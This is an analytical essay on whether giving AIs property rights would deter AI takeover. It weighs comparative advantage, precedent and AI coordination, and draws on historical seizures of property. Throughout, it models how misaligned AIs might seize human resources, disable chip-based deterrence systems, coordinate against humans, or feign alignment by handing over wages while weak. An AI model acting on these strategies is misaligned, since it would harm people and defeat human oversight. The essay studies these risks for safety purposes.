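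As Salib and Goldstein say, rights give an AI something to lose, but the threat of losing it works only if somebody can detect what the AI has done. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by committing a crime, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything it owns. The crime would still leave it with 1.2 times its original wealth on average. Confiscation would deter this AI only if the chance of catching it were above one half.

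### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while AIs want something that humans can supply. At first this could be land, energy or computers. But the authors concede that such trade would stop once AIs had bought the resources they wanted, so in the long run human labour has to be worth buying.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to outperform humans at every task of economic value. Even then, humans could have a comparative advantage, meaning they could do some work at a lower opportunity cost than AIs. They give the example of a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

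Alice hires Betty because Alice's own time is limited. AIs can copy themselves, so time would not limit them in the same way. The argument therefore works only if AIs are short of something else that human workers do not use up.

In the paper's example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but has too few computer chips. It could use a robot to maintain its servers, but the robot would need chips that the AI could otherwise use to find primes. A human technician needs food and sleep but no chips, so the AI gains by hiring one. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy instead, because humans need energy to live and, by assumption, do the job less efficiently than the robot. The AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

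Salib and Goldstein took this reasoning largely from the economist Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) tried to persuade technologists that people might keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at everything. In one of his examples, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it should go there and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

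Technologists often told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would become. He answered that cheaper AI would make society richer, and that a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using AI for medicine would keep rising. His argument requires that there always be enough new uses nearly as valuable as the existing ones. This assumption is less obvious for an economy than for an AI that collects prime numbers, which never run out.

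Smith also saw that competition for energy could be a problem. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things but were still replaced, because they competed with motor vehicles for city land and for people's time and care, and owners found better uses for both. Similarly, if AI could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food.

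He gave two reasons to think this would not happen. Chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits computing power. He also expected governments to step in before people starved. About two years later, he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* and presented it as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

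Smith's essay assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and it lists the possibility that AI might demand ownership of itself as a separate worry. That assumption would not hold under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would let AIs own what they earn. In Smith's future, rich people gladly pay $2,000 to see a doctor. Misaligned AIs would have no use for doctors or haircuts, so if they held most of the wealth, demand for human work would depend much more on jobs like server maintenance. Governments might also find it harder to ration energy if the AIs were rich and influential.

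### When a wage does not cover the cost of living

Comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from some trade, but not that people can live on what they earn. Suppose a robot can service ten racks of servers in an hour. Running it takes a chip that could earn $20 an hour in research, plus $10 an hour in electricity and repairs, so each rack costs the AI $3. A woman who services one rack an hour is worth hiring at any wage up to $3 an hour, or $24 for an eight-hour day. If food, housing and energy cost her $15 a day, she can earn enough to live on.

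If better software let the robot do the same work with a tenth of the chip time, a rack would cost the AI only $1.20, so it would pay her at most $9.60 a day. If she accepted $9, the AI would still save money by hiring her and she would still have a comparative advantage, but she would be unable to feed and house herself.

| Situation | Highest daily wage | Daily cost of living | Can she live on it? |
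|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $24 | $15 | Yes |
| Robot needs a tenth of the chip time | $9.60 | $15 | No |
| AIs bid up land and energy | $24 | $40 | No |
| Chips become ten times as valuable in research | $168 | $15 | Yes |

The last row shows the effect Smith has in mind, which depends on the robot still needing a whole chip. If chips became ten times as valuable but the robot needed only a tenth as much chip time, the wage ceiling would be $24 again. The principle of comparative advantage does not determine which change would be larger.

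Her actual wage could be far below the ceiling. When Filan raised this, Salib agreed that with a large oversupply of workers, "the labor gets bid down to almost zero and everybody dies". Filan also doubted that a far more intelligent AI would find it worthwhile to explain jobs to people. In the starting case, suppose that instructing the woman takes a tenth of an hour of chip time per rack. That costs the AI $2, so the most it would pay her falls from $3 to $1 an hour. The robot needs the same chip time per rack, so hiring her would save no chip time.

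Several writers have objected to relying on comparative advantage. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon writes that nothing in economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how the gains would be distributed. Steve Newman, replying to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, argues that it rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was developed for. One such assumption is a fixed supply of workers. AI owners can build more chips and robots, whereas trading countries cannot manufacture more workers.

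Economic research has not settled what would happen to wages. Salib and Goldstein describe the literature as small, and Salib told Filan he thought existing models allow wages either to fall quickly to zero or to stay high for a long time. The optimistic case relies partly on the Baumol effect: as machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts towards whatever still needs slow human work. This happened in the twentieth century, when farming and manufacturing became more efficient and shrank as a share of the economy. It can continue only while some work still needs people or buyers insist on a human.

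The paper also cites a 2025 working paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek for the consensus that capital and labour are complements, so that more machines make workers more valuable. It says the record does not show the substantial fall in labour's share of income that should have occurred as capital accumulated if machines were good substitutes for workers. But machines needed people to run them throughout that period, so the record is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can run without people.

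People with land or shares could get by without wages. But their safety would then depend on AIs respecting property that the AIs could use themselves, at a time when human work gave the AIs little reason to respect it and the gains from trade in the model were smallest.

### AIs strong enough to take everything

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that rights would restrain AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They write "We are dead either way" about a world where such systems came first. But they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to lose nothing by going to war, because it would have to win before humans could wreck the resources it wanted.

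In the interview with Filan, Salib offered a human comparison. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without facing a serious military obstacle, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because war uses up resources and trade brings continuing gains. This is a fair example of a strong party that still wants what the weaker one produces, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that could produce the same goods more cheaply itself.

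Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become unstoppable, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, war would happen anyway without rights, so at worst rights delay it. But they admit that the delay could hurt humans, who might have won an early war and learned from it but would lose the later one.

They therefore want rights to come with duties. AIs would have to disclose information to regulators. They could not invest in weapons or influence, and could improve themselves only under human oversight. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Fines would reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. These limits are important to the argument because without them the AIs' expected gains from attacking would keep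 growing with their wealth.

One proposal for deterring an AI takeover is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attempted one. People could live without those chips more easily than AIs could. The system would not have to work every time, since even a moderate chance of losing the chips would make war less attractive. But the threat would also give an AI a reason to disable the system or to build its own chip factories beyond the system's reach.

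The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers systems far beyond that range in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), a response to people who hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AIs would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. But the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky concludes that if the AIs do not care about humans, "they will not spare just a little sunlight to keep Earth alive".

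He compares hoping to buy the sunlight from the AIs to planning to get the $77 from Arnault. Arnault would pay only for something he wanted and could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Humans would likewise have to offer work worth more to the AIs than the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein say this condition fails when AIs are short of energy.

Smith and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether governments could control AIs than about comparative advantage. Both accept that AIs could outbid humans for energy, but Smith expects governments to prevent this, while Yudkowsky is describing AIs that no government could stop.

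Arnault does not give strangers $77, but Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out that he does not take $77 from them either, even though nobody could put up much of a fight against his lawyers and guards. People already have the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the AIs would have to take it from them. Arnault has reason not to steal because others can enforce the law against him and because he needs the law to protect his own fortune. AIs too strong to punish would lack the first reason, but they might still have the second.

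## Whether seizing human property would endanger the AIs' own

According to the precedent argument, AIs would spare human property because seizing it would put every other owner's property at risk, including the AIs' own. Unlike the argument from trade, it does not depend on human work having any value.

### From retirees to Alaskans

Hanson warned in his Quillette essay that whoever starts a first grabby revolution might become the next target. The first revolution is hard to organise, he wrote, but it might make later ones easier. His example of possible victims was retired people, whom working adults could kill for their savings.

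In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace argues that a second revolution would be easier than the first. She describes law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack. To rob a minority, plotters have to persuade those who hold most of the power to abandon that commitment together. Anyone they approach might report them, so each new recruit makes discovery more likely. But once a majority has robbed one minority, people expect the next plot to find supporters too, so they are more willing to join it. The winners gain the minority's property, but they now belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities.

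Grace saw nothing in this that depends on human nature. She also noted that it is hard to test, because people may leave the elderly alone out of sympathy rather than fear of setting a precedent. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test, since they get less sympathy. Grace thought they usually fare much better than they would without law, but she had not looked into it extensively.

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that affection for Alaskans is part of the answer, but he thinks the larger part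 is that a total seizure would make owners everywhere fear they were next. There would also be less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing, as he says Russians did under the Bolsheviks' War Communism.

The Alaskan case is a thought experiment, and Assadi told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he did not mean it as evidence. It also makes restraint look easy, because seizing Alaska's trillion dollars would give every other American only about $3,000, a poor return for putting the country's system of property in doubt. AIs would have more to gain, since humans own far more relative to AIs than Alaskans do relative to other Americans.

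### How much there is to take

Suppose ten AIs own 100 each and humans own 50 in total. If the AIs seize the humans' property and share it equally, each gains 5 and has 105. But the seizure also raises each AI's risk of losing everything later. An added risk of *q* leaves it with (1 − *q*) × 105 on average, which is more than its original 100 only if *q* is below about 4.8 per cent. This threshold is higher if humans own more.

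| Humans own | Each AI gains | Seizure pays if the added risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 900 | 90% |

In this example, the break-even risk always equals humans' share of total wealth, assuming an AI would lose what it seized along with everything else it owned. If it could spend the seized wealth first, the threshold in the first row would be 5 per cent, and in the second row seizure would be profitable at any risk short of certainty. An AI that minded losses more than it valued gains would be more cautious, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible might not be.

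The precedent argument is therefore weakest while humans still own most things, as they do now. Until AIs are rich, people need some other protection, such as the AIs' weakness or their need for human help. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. By the time AIs could rob humans, they will have more to lose than to gain from it if their wealth has grown at least as fast as their power, but not if they became strong before they became rich.

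Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an extreme case in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the human residents would end up with nearly all the power. The mice are both the richest owners and the weakest, the combination in the bottom row of the table.

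Economic damage makes seizure less attractive. If frightened owners invested less and everything lost 5 per cent of its value, each AI in the first row would have slightly less than its original 100, even if it faced no risk of being robbed itself. In the second row, values would have to fall by half to cancel the gain.

The danger from a precedent can also last a long time, which matters to a patient AI. Suppose the AIs live on the income from their property and have a discount factor of 0.95 a year. In the first row, an extra 0.26 percentage points of annual risk of losing that property would cancel the gain from seizure. At a discount factor of 0.99, 0.05 points would be enough. Patience encourages restraint here because the cost recurs every year, whereas it made conquest more attractive in the earlier example based on Garfinkel and Skaperdas, where the cost of fighting came only once.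 If humans own 1,000, however, the extra risk would have to reach 5.3 points a year for the less patient AIs and 1 point for the more patient ones.

AIs might also take only part of what humans own. Suppose they take 30 per cent of the 1,000, so each gains 30. If the precedent is that the strong may take 30 per cent from the weak, each AI stands to lose 39 of its 130. Seizure is then profitable at any added risk below 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for taking everything. Assadi's argument therefore gives humans less reason to expect protection from losing part of their property than from losing all of it at once. He agreed with Filan that partial expropriation has sometimes been economically rational, and he expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property.

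### One AI or many

An AI stronger than the rest of the world combined would not need to worry about other owners. Assadi accepts that it would have no practical reason to refrain from stealing everything, so his case depends partly on a forecast that no such AI will appear.

The usual route to a single dominant AI is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software so fast that nobody else can keep up. Assadi draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion occurs if *r* is above 1, and improvement fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 at about 50 per cent, but calls the available estimates extremely noisy. Recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data.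 During an explosion, the supply of chips would hardly change and AIs would have to generate all their data themselves. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

He also expects a long period in which AIs and humans need each other, because AI abilities develop unevenly. When he wrote the essay, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Agents can now complete long computer tasks, so this period may be shorter than that example suggested. The argument works only if the period lasts long enough for AIs to acquire property under human law and come to depend on it.

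Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. They think several AIs might jointly build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid losses from competition. Assadi told Filan that he saw no point in merging minds. More simply, there could be few independent owners if many of the AIs are copies with a shared goal. Yudkowsky and Soares count such copies as one AI, however many there are, and on that definition a million agents might amount to only three or four parties. Grace notes that three agents who hold half the world's power could organise a takeover more easily than millions could.

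Assadi told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10 per cent even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. A large part of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy.

### If AIs can trust one another

Property rights let parties who cannot fully trust one another work and invest side by side. Assadi acknowledges that AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need them. He doubts that intelligence alone brings perfect coordination, since rational parties still hide information and struggle to commit to future actions. Sharing source code would help less than it might seem, because neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them.

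The most promising device he considers is a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party might secretly build in a back door, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a similar device would work. They expect that AIs could examine each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to make this easier, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both sides trust. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

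Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly, but seizing human property would require much less coordination. The AIs would need only one believable promise that the seizure would stop at humans. Weaker AIs might still be unable to check that promise, for the same reason that humans could not.

Economists have studied a similar problem in juntas, where no outside authority stops members from turning on one another. Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas tend towards one-man rule, but Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found the opposite when members look far enough ahead. A large junta can last because its members cannot commit to stopping after they remove one of their number. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the same economists showed that under simple majority rule a coalition of three or more can be self-enforcing, while a coalition of two generally cannot.

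This logic sometimes protects humans. Suppose that any group with more than half of the remaining strength can eliminate everyone else. Two AIs have strengths of 6 and 8, and humans have a strength of 3. Together the AIs could eliminate the humans, but the stronger AI could then eliminate the weaker one. The weaker AI foresees this and refuses to take part.

A third AI can change the result. If three AIs have strengths of 6, 8 and 10 and humans have a strength of 1, the AIs can eliminate the humans and then stop. Any two of the AIs could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker would refuse to take part. Each AI's fear of being removed next keeps the AIs at peace with one another but doesn't protect the humans.

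That example assumes that everyone's strength is known to all and never changes. If AIs kept overtaking one another, none could be sure where the eliminations would end, so sparing humans would be the safer choice for more of them.

### Whether AIs could rob only humans

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could violate human property rights and still reliably respect those of other AIs. They think AIs could easily tell the two apart, just as a person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that he steals from his neighbours. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to Assadi's proposal in *Dos Capital* (2026), also expects AIs to coordinate on taking human property while respecting each other's, if humans do not lose their wealth fast enough by other means. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea. However,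 the sea, unlike an AI that owns property, has nothing to lose by ignoring the card.

How much a theft from humans would alarm other AIs depends on what they already expect. Suppose one AI in ten would rob anybody weaker, and the other nine would never rob another AI. If both kinds always take human property when they can, seeing an AI do so leaves the chance that it is a general robber at 10 per cent. If the other nine take human property only a twentieth as often, that chance rises to 69 per cent. Stealing from humans therefore damages an AI's reputation only where most AIs already respect human property. Either taking or respecting human property could become a self-sustaining habit, so it matters a great deal which one AIs form first.

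Assadi answers comparisons with animals by pointing out that people can't make an ant understand an offer. If they could, he says, they might hire ants to clean pipes, an example he takes from Grace. Humans can understand offers from AIs. He compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand how Amazon organises its warehouses and contracts, but Amazon does not seize his stall. When Filan suggested that AIs might trade in ways that humans can't understand, Assadi replied that people could still take part at the level they understood, provided that both sides had started in the same property system.

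However, courts could punish Amazon for seizing the ice cream seller's stall, so his safety is better evidence that deterrence works than that a powerful actor would restrain itself without it. The stall would also be worth very little to Amazon, whereas human property would at first be worth an enormous amount to AIs.

Filan offered pigs as a harder case. They do not understand contracts, but in some sense they understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. If the precedent argument were right, people might spare pigs for fear that powerful AIs would one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that animals themselves do not follow any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He added that perhaps the argument should make him a vegetarian again. Filan's impression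 was that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most of them still eat meat. So even among people who do think about stronger successors, few seem to change their diet because of it.

Hanson thinks people who fear AI are "othering" AIs, meaning that they mark them out as a group for suspicion, exclusion or hostility. Whether AIs would see humans as a separate class is part of this wider dispute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's charge in an essay, and a reader commented that Hanson also rejects the idea that AIs are a natural coalition. Smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else, the reader wrote, but they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one side. Another reader replied that if AIs are not aligned with humans, the outcome may look much the same to humans even if AIs never unite.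 For instance, two rival groups of AIs might both want the same human-owned power station. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power.

Grace, who is sympathetic to the precedent argument, sees a clear line between humans and AIs as the main danger to it. Such a line would help plotters recruit, because everyone could guess who would be on which side. And if no other line in society were as obvious, robbing humans might look like a special case that set no precedent. She would therefore welcome many kinds of robots and human–robot mixtures, along with friendships and trade between humans and AIs. Hanson, who had already argued for a shared law, added in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) that humans and robots should live intermingled.

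Assadi thinks present law draws the line in exactly the wrong place, between humans and AIs. If every AI is property and every human is a potential owner, AIs have an obvious reason to unite against humans, and he notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. Equal rights would blur that line. But the special duties that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs with rights would keep it in law, even if they also kept AIs from growing strong enough to seize property.

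### Useful and useless owners

Filan suggested that AIs might expropriate everyone who produces nothing, rather than all humans, and leave productive owners alone. Humans living on dividends would then lose all their property, but a working AI would have little to fear from the precedent.

Assadi answers that AIs that work today will later have to live on their savings. He imagines three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. The A AIs still have jobs when humans no longer do, but better models will eventually replace them too. A rule that the strong may liquidate useless owners would then apply to them. Assadi also wondered whether AIs might simply want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though he did not want to rest the argument on that.

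Filan suggested that AI might eventually become impossible to improve. Assadi thought that demand might keep changing even then. For example, the AIs best at making one kind of novelty bracelet could lose their jobs when children moved on to another. Assadi also asked why humans could not avoid obsolescence through upgrades if AIs could. Filan expected AIs to be easier to upgrade because they can be designed with upgrades in mind, while humans did not evolve to be upgraded.

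The argument from obsolescence works best for AIs that build up wealth for later use and cannot rely on their successors to use it as they would. An AI that turned each month's wages into paperclips would own little else when a better model took its job, and others might not want to steal the paperclips. An AI also wouldn't mind being replaced if the new model shared its goals and inherited its property.

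The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined an economy in which they do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi replied that robbing humans could provoke something like a general strike among the weaker AIs, who would no longer work for the same wages. If the weaker AIs earn 40 a year and demand a tenth more to make up for the new danger, the extra 4 a year would cost the most capable AIs 80 in present value, at a discount factor of 0.95. They would therefore lose by seizing human property worth less than 80.

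The best AIs might respond by eliminating the weaker ones as well and running more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan pointed out that human conquerors, such as Americans seizing Alaska, could not fill the land with copies of themselves. Assadi countered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing expropriation could destroy theirs first. He also thought that an efficient economy might always use small, cheap models for repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to build replacements. Filan considered it an open question whether computers would be easier to wreck than land, since owners would spend more on protecting them as they became more valuable.

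### When one seizure leads to others

Even if every AI had good reason to preserve property rights, one of them might still make a mistake or have unusual goals. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize some property, and that one seizure could set off others. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. With 1,000 it is over 99 per cent. The precedent argument depends on there being many independent AIs, but having more of them also makes an attempted seizure more likely.

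Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and agreed that after one AI seized property, the others would have less reason not to. But he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on. If they stopped nine in ten attempts before any property was taken, the chance of at least one success would fall to 4.9 per cent with 100 AIs and 39 per cent with 1,000.

However, each AI would prefer that others do the policing. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treated citizens' protection of their rights against officials as a coordination problem. Citizens' differences make it hard for them to agree without central direction. AIs would differ too. One that did most of its business with the offender, or expected a share of the seized property, would have less reason to intervene than one that feared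 being next. Filan also pointed out that policing is difficult when the offender is in charge, as Andrew Jackson was when he broke the American government's agreements with the Cherokee.

Gradual progress would make policing easier, because no AI would ever be far ahead of all the others. It would also give AIs time to acquire property before they could take it by force. Assadi writes that the usefulness of AI property rights depends on how fast AI progresses.

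### Paying AIs to make alignment pay

Assadi's second reason for giving AIs property rights is that companies would then have a strong commercial incentive to solve alignment. If an AI could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training only if the AI chose to hand some of them over, and Assadi thinks only an aligned AI would do so. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly suggests that aligned AIs could demonstrate their alignment by donating income to humans.

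Filan wondered whether this was secretly a proposal to pause AI development, since companies might stop building AIs that could keep their earnings. Assadi called it a conditional pause that would apply only if alignment proved hard. Filan also thought the danger of an AI revolt already gives companies a reason to work on alignment. Assadi replied that a company bears only part of the harm from a revolt but would receive all the wages its AI handed over to it.

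Assadi believes that training a model costs about as much as running it over its lifetime. If each costs 50 and the AI earns 150, it has 100 left after paying its running costs, and the developer breaks even if the AI gives it half of that. As a compromise, Assadi suggests the law could give the developer a partial ownership stake in the AI. But a half stake would cover the training cost whatever the AI wanted, which would remove most of the financial pressure to align it.

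The payments would also be weak evidence of alignment. A misaligned AI might hand over its wages while it was weak and stop once nobody could make it continue. Filan thought stories about AIs deceiving their developers would become more plausible as AIs learned to carry out longer tasks. He also said that if developers could reliably make an AI give away its wages, they could probably make it do whatever else they wanted, so property rights would hardly be needed for safety.

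Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if alignment were guaranteed permanently. He expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align, but their successors to drift as people copy some AIs more than others and values change along the way. Companies might stop building AIs that no longer paid them. But the AIs that had already drifted would still own whatever they had earned, and they would lose nothing by withholding future wages from human shareholders.

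## How wealth and power have changed hands in the past

Like Assadi's Alaskans, many real owners in history were weaker than the people around them. How well their record supports Hanson's claim about the past century depends on what "most change" means.

### What to count

How peaceful past transfers of property look depends on how they are measured. In a hypothetical valley, families make 999 ordinary sales over a century, each worth 1. An army then takes property worth 3,000 in total from a quarter of the families. If the seizure counts as one transfer, 99.9 per cent of transfers were peaceful, but three-quarters of the property that moved, by value, was taken by force. Measured by the number of people involved, everyone has traded at some point and the army has robbed one family in four.

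In the real world, peaceful changes are also far more common. Americans leave or lose about 5 million jobs in a typical month, almost always without violence. A standard count using the business scholar Stephen Kobrin's method lists only 598 forced takeovers of foreign firms in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985.

Nobody has added up the value of all the property that has been seized. Even for American companies alone, GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by the audit office of Congress, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures. Counting new wealth as "change" favours Hanson, because world output is more than twenty times what it was in 1913, so people have created most of today's wealth since then rather than taking it from earlier owners. But finding out whether existing owners keep their property requires leaving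 growth out and comparing seizures with other transfers.

Force looks much more important when measured by the number of people it affected. Around 1980, roughly a third of humanity lived under communist governments, most of which had taken over land and industry.

Seizures can ruin many owners over time even if the yearly risk is low. If each owner has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing everything each year, about one in three will be ruined within a century. Hanson himself writes in Quillette that a fast-growing AI economy might put people through thousands of years of change in one lifetime. If the risk of seizure depends on the amount of change rather than the number of years, a low historical yearly rate is not very reassuring.

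### Change through markets and ordinary law

Leading firms often lose their position without being robbed. *Fortune* magazine first listed the 500 largest American industrial companies in 1955, and the economist Mark Perry found only 52 of them on the 2019 list. This comparison overstates the turnover somewhat, because *Fortune* began to include service companies in the 1990s. Many of the missing firms had merged with others, which usually means their shareholders were paid.

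The move out of farming affected far more people. Agriculture employed about 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000. Most people who left farming did so for better wages or because they could not compete with larger farms. The Soviet Union forced part of the same move around 1930, when Stalin pushed labour and food out of the countryside. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate that the famine that followed caused 5.5 to 6.5 million premature deaths.

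China's rise since 1978 is probably Hanson's best case. Its share of world output, at market exchange rates, rose from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent in the early 2020s, and it fought no war with the large economies it overtook. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. Some of the gain came from undoing an earlier seizure of land. The political scientist Albertus writes in *On unstable ground* that Chinese farming became productive only after the state broke up its collectives and let families work their own plots.

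Even this rise involved a lot of compulsory taking. A 2011 survey by Landesa, a land-rights organisation, found that the state had taken land in 43 per cent of villages since the late 1990s. Farmers received about $18,000 an acre on average, while officials resold land for about $740,000 an acre. This was expropriation by the definition used here, although it was mostly legal and happened in peacetime.

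Britain's landed aristocracy declined more slowly. Cheap grain from overseas cut the price of wheat from about 57 shillings a quarter in 1877 to 23 in 1894, and rents fell with it. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8 per cent, and raised that rate to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Many families sold their land. A contemporary estimate that a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after 1918 is probably too high, but sales were certainly heavy. The aristocracy lost most of its political power over the same period. Nobody drove the owners out by force, and many stayed rich, but the steepest tax rises came with the two world wars, so it is hard to say how much of the decline would have happened without them.

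### Two ways of ending slavery

Abolition falls outside Hanson's century, but it is a rare case of two countries making the same change in property by different means.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 set aside £20 million, about 40 per cent of the British government's annual spending, to compensate the owners of some 800,000 enslaved people. Parliament respected the property of people who had influence there, but gave the enslaved nothing for the labour taken from them over generations. Most had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Abolition also followed violence in Jamaica, where up to 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt at the end of 1831 and the authorities executed hundreds of them.

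The United States ended slavery through war rather than by compensating slave owners. In 1860 American owners held nearly 4 million people, with a market value of about $3 billion. The economists Claudia Goldin and Frank Lewis later estimated the direct cost of the Civil War at about $6.7 billion, so buying everyone's freedom would have been cheaper, even without counting the more than 600,000 deaths. Research cited by Markevich and Harrison found that production in the Confederacy fell by half and real wages fell to 11 per cent of their pre-war level. Lincoln offered compensation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but they turned it down. The war is a clear example of Fearon's puzzle, because a settlement existed that would have left most people on both sides better off.

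Hanson considers a mild AI revolution in which AIs seize only the ownership of themselves. He thinks humans would lose little, because AIs are easy to copy and competition among them would keep their wages near subsistence. Slave owners in the American South had far more to lose and were willing to fight over it. An owner whose AI earned large profits would have a similar reason to resist, so Hanson's conclusion depends on his forecast that AI wages would be low.

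### The scale of seizure since 1914

Communist governments carried out the largest seizures. The Bolsheviks took land, banks and factories in Russia from 1917, and other communist parties did the same in eastern Europe, Asia and Cuba. China's Communist Party seized all private land after winning the civil war in the late 1940s and organized some 430 million people into collectives. Albertus describes how poor harvests under this system helped cause the Great Famine.

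The world wars destroyed property and gave governments new powers to take it. Markevich and Harrison estimate that at least 13 million people died prematurely on Soviet territory between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War. The Second World War caused more than 26 million premature deaths there.

About 520,000 Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1 per cent of the population. Nazi officials pressed them to sell businesses far below their value, taxed those who emigrated and fined the Jewish community a billion Reichsmarks in 1938. From November 1941, the state confiscated the property deported Jews left behind. Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews across Europe.

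In August 1972, Uganda's president, Idi Amin, gave most of the country's Asians ninety days to leave. At least 50,000 went, and the government handed out more than 5,000 of their firms, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers.

| Seizure or count | Period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese collectives | 1950s | Some 430 million people |
| Robbery of German Jews | 1933–45 | About 520,000 people in 1933 |
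| Expulsion of Uganda's Asians | 1972 | At least 50,000 people |
| Foreign firms in developing countries | 1960–85 | 598 acts |
| Land redistribution outside Latin America | Since 1900 | 54 episodes, hundreds of millions of recipients |

Kobrin defined an act as the forced sale or surrender of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so taking forty banks can count as one act, just as taking a single mine does. Of the 598 acts, 374 were carried out by 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries. Those 28 averaged about 13 acts each, while the rest averaged less than one. Most governments rarely seized foreign firms, but investors faced a serious risk under the few that did so often.

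In *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, a chapter of a book on land reform, Albertus (2015) found 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. With Latin America included, more than a third of the world's countries went through at least one. More than 80 per cent of the reforms outside Latin America happened where the ruling elite had split from the landowners and few institutions constrained that elite. Landowners were therefore most at risk when the people in power no longer needed them as allies, and humans would be in a similar position if AIs stopped depending on them.

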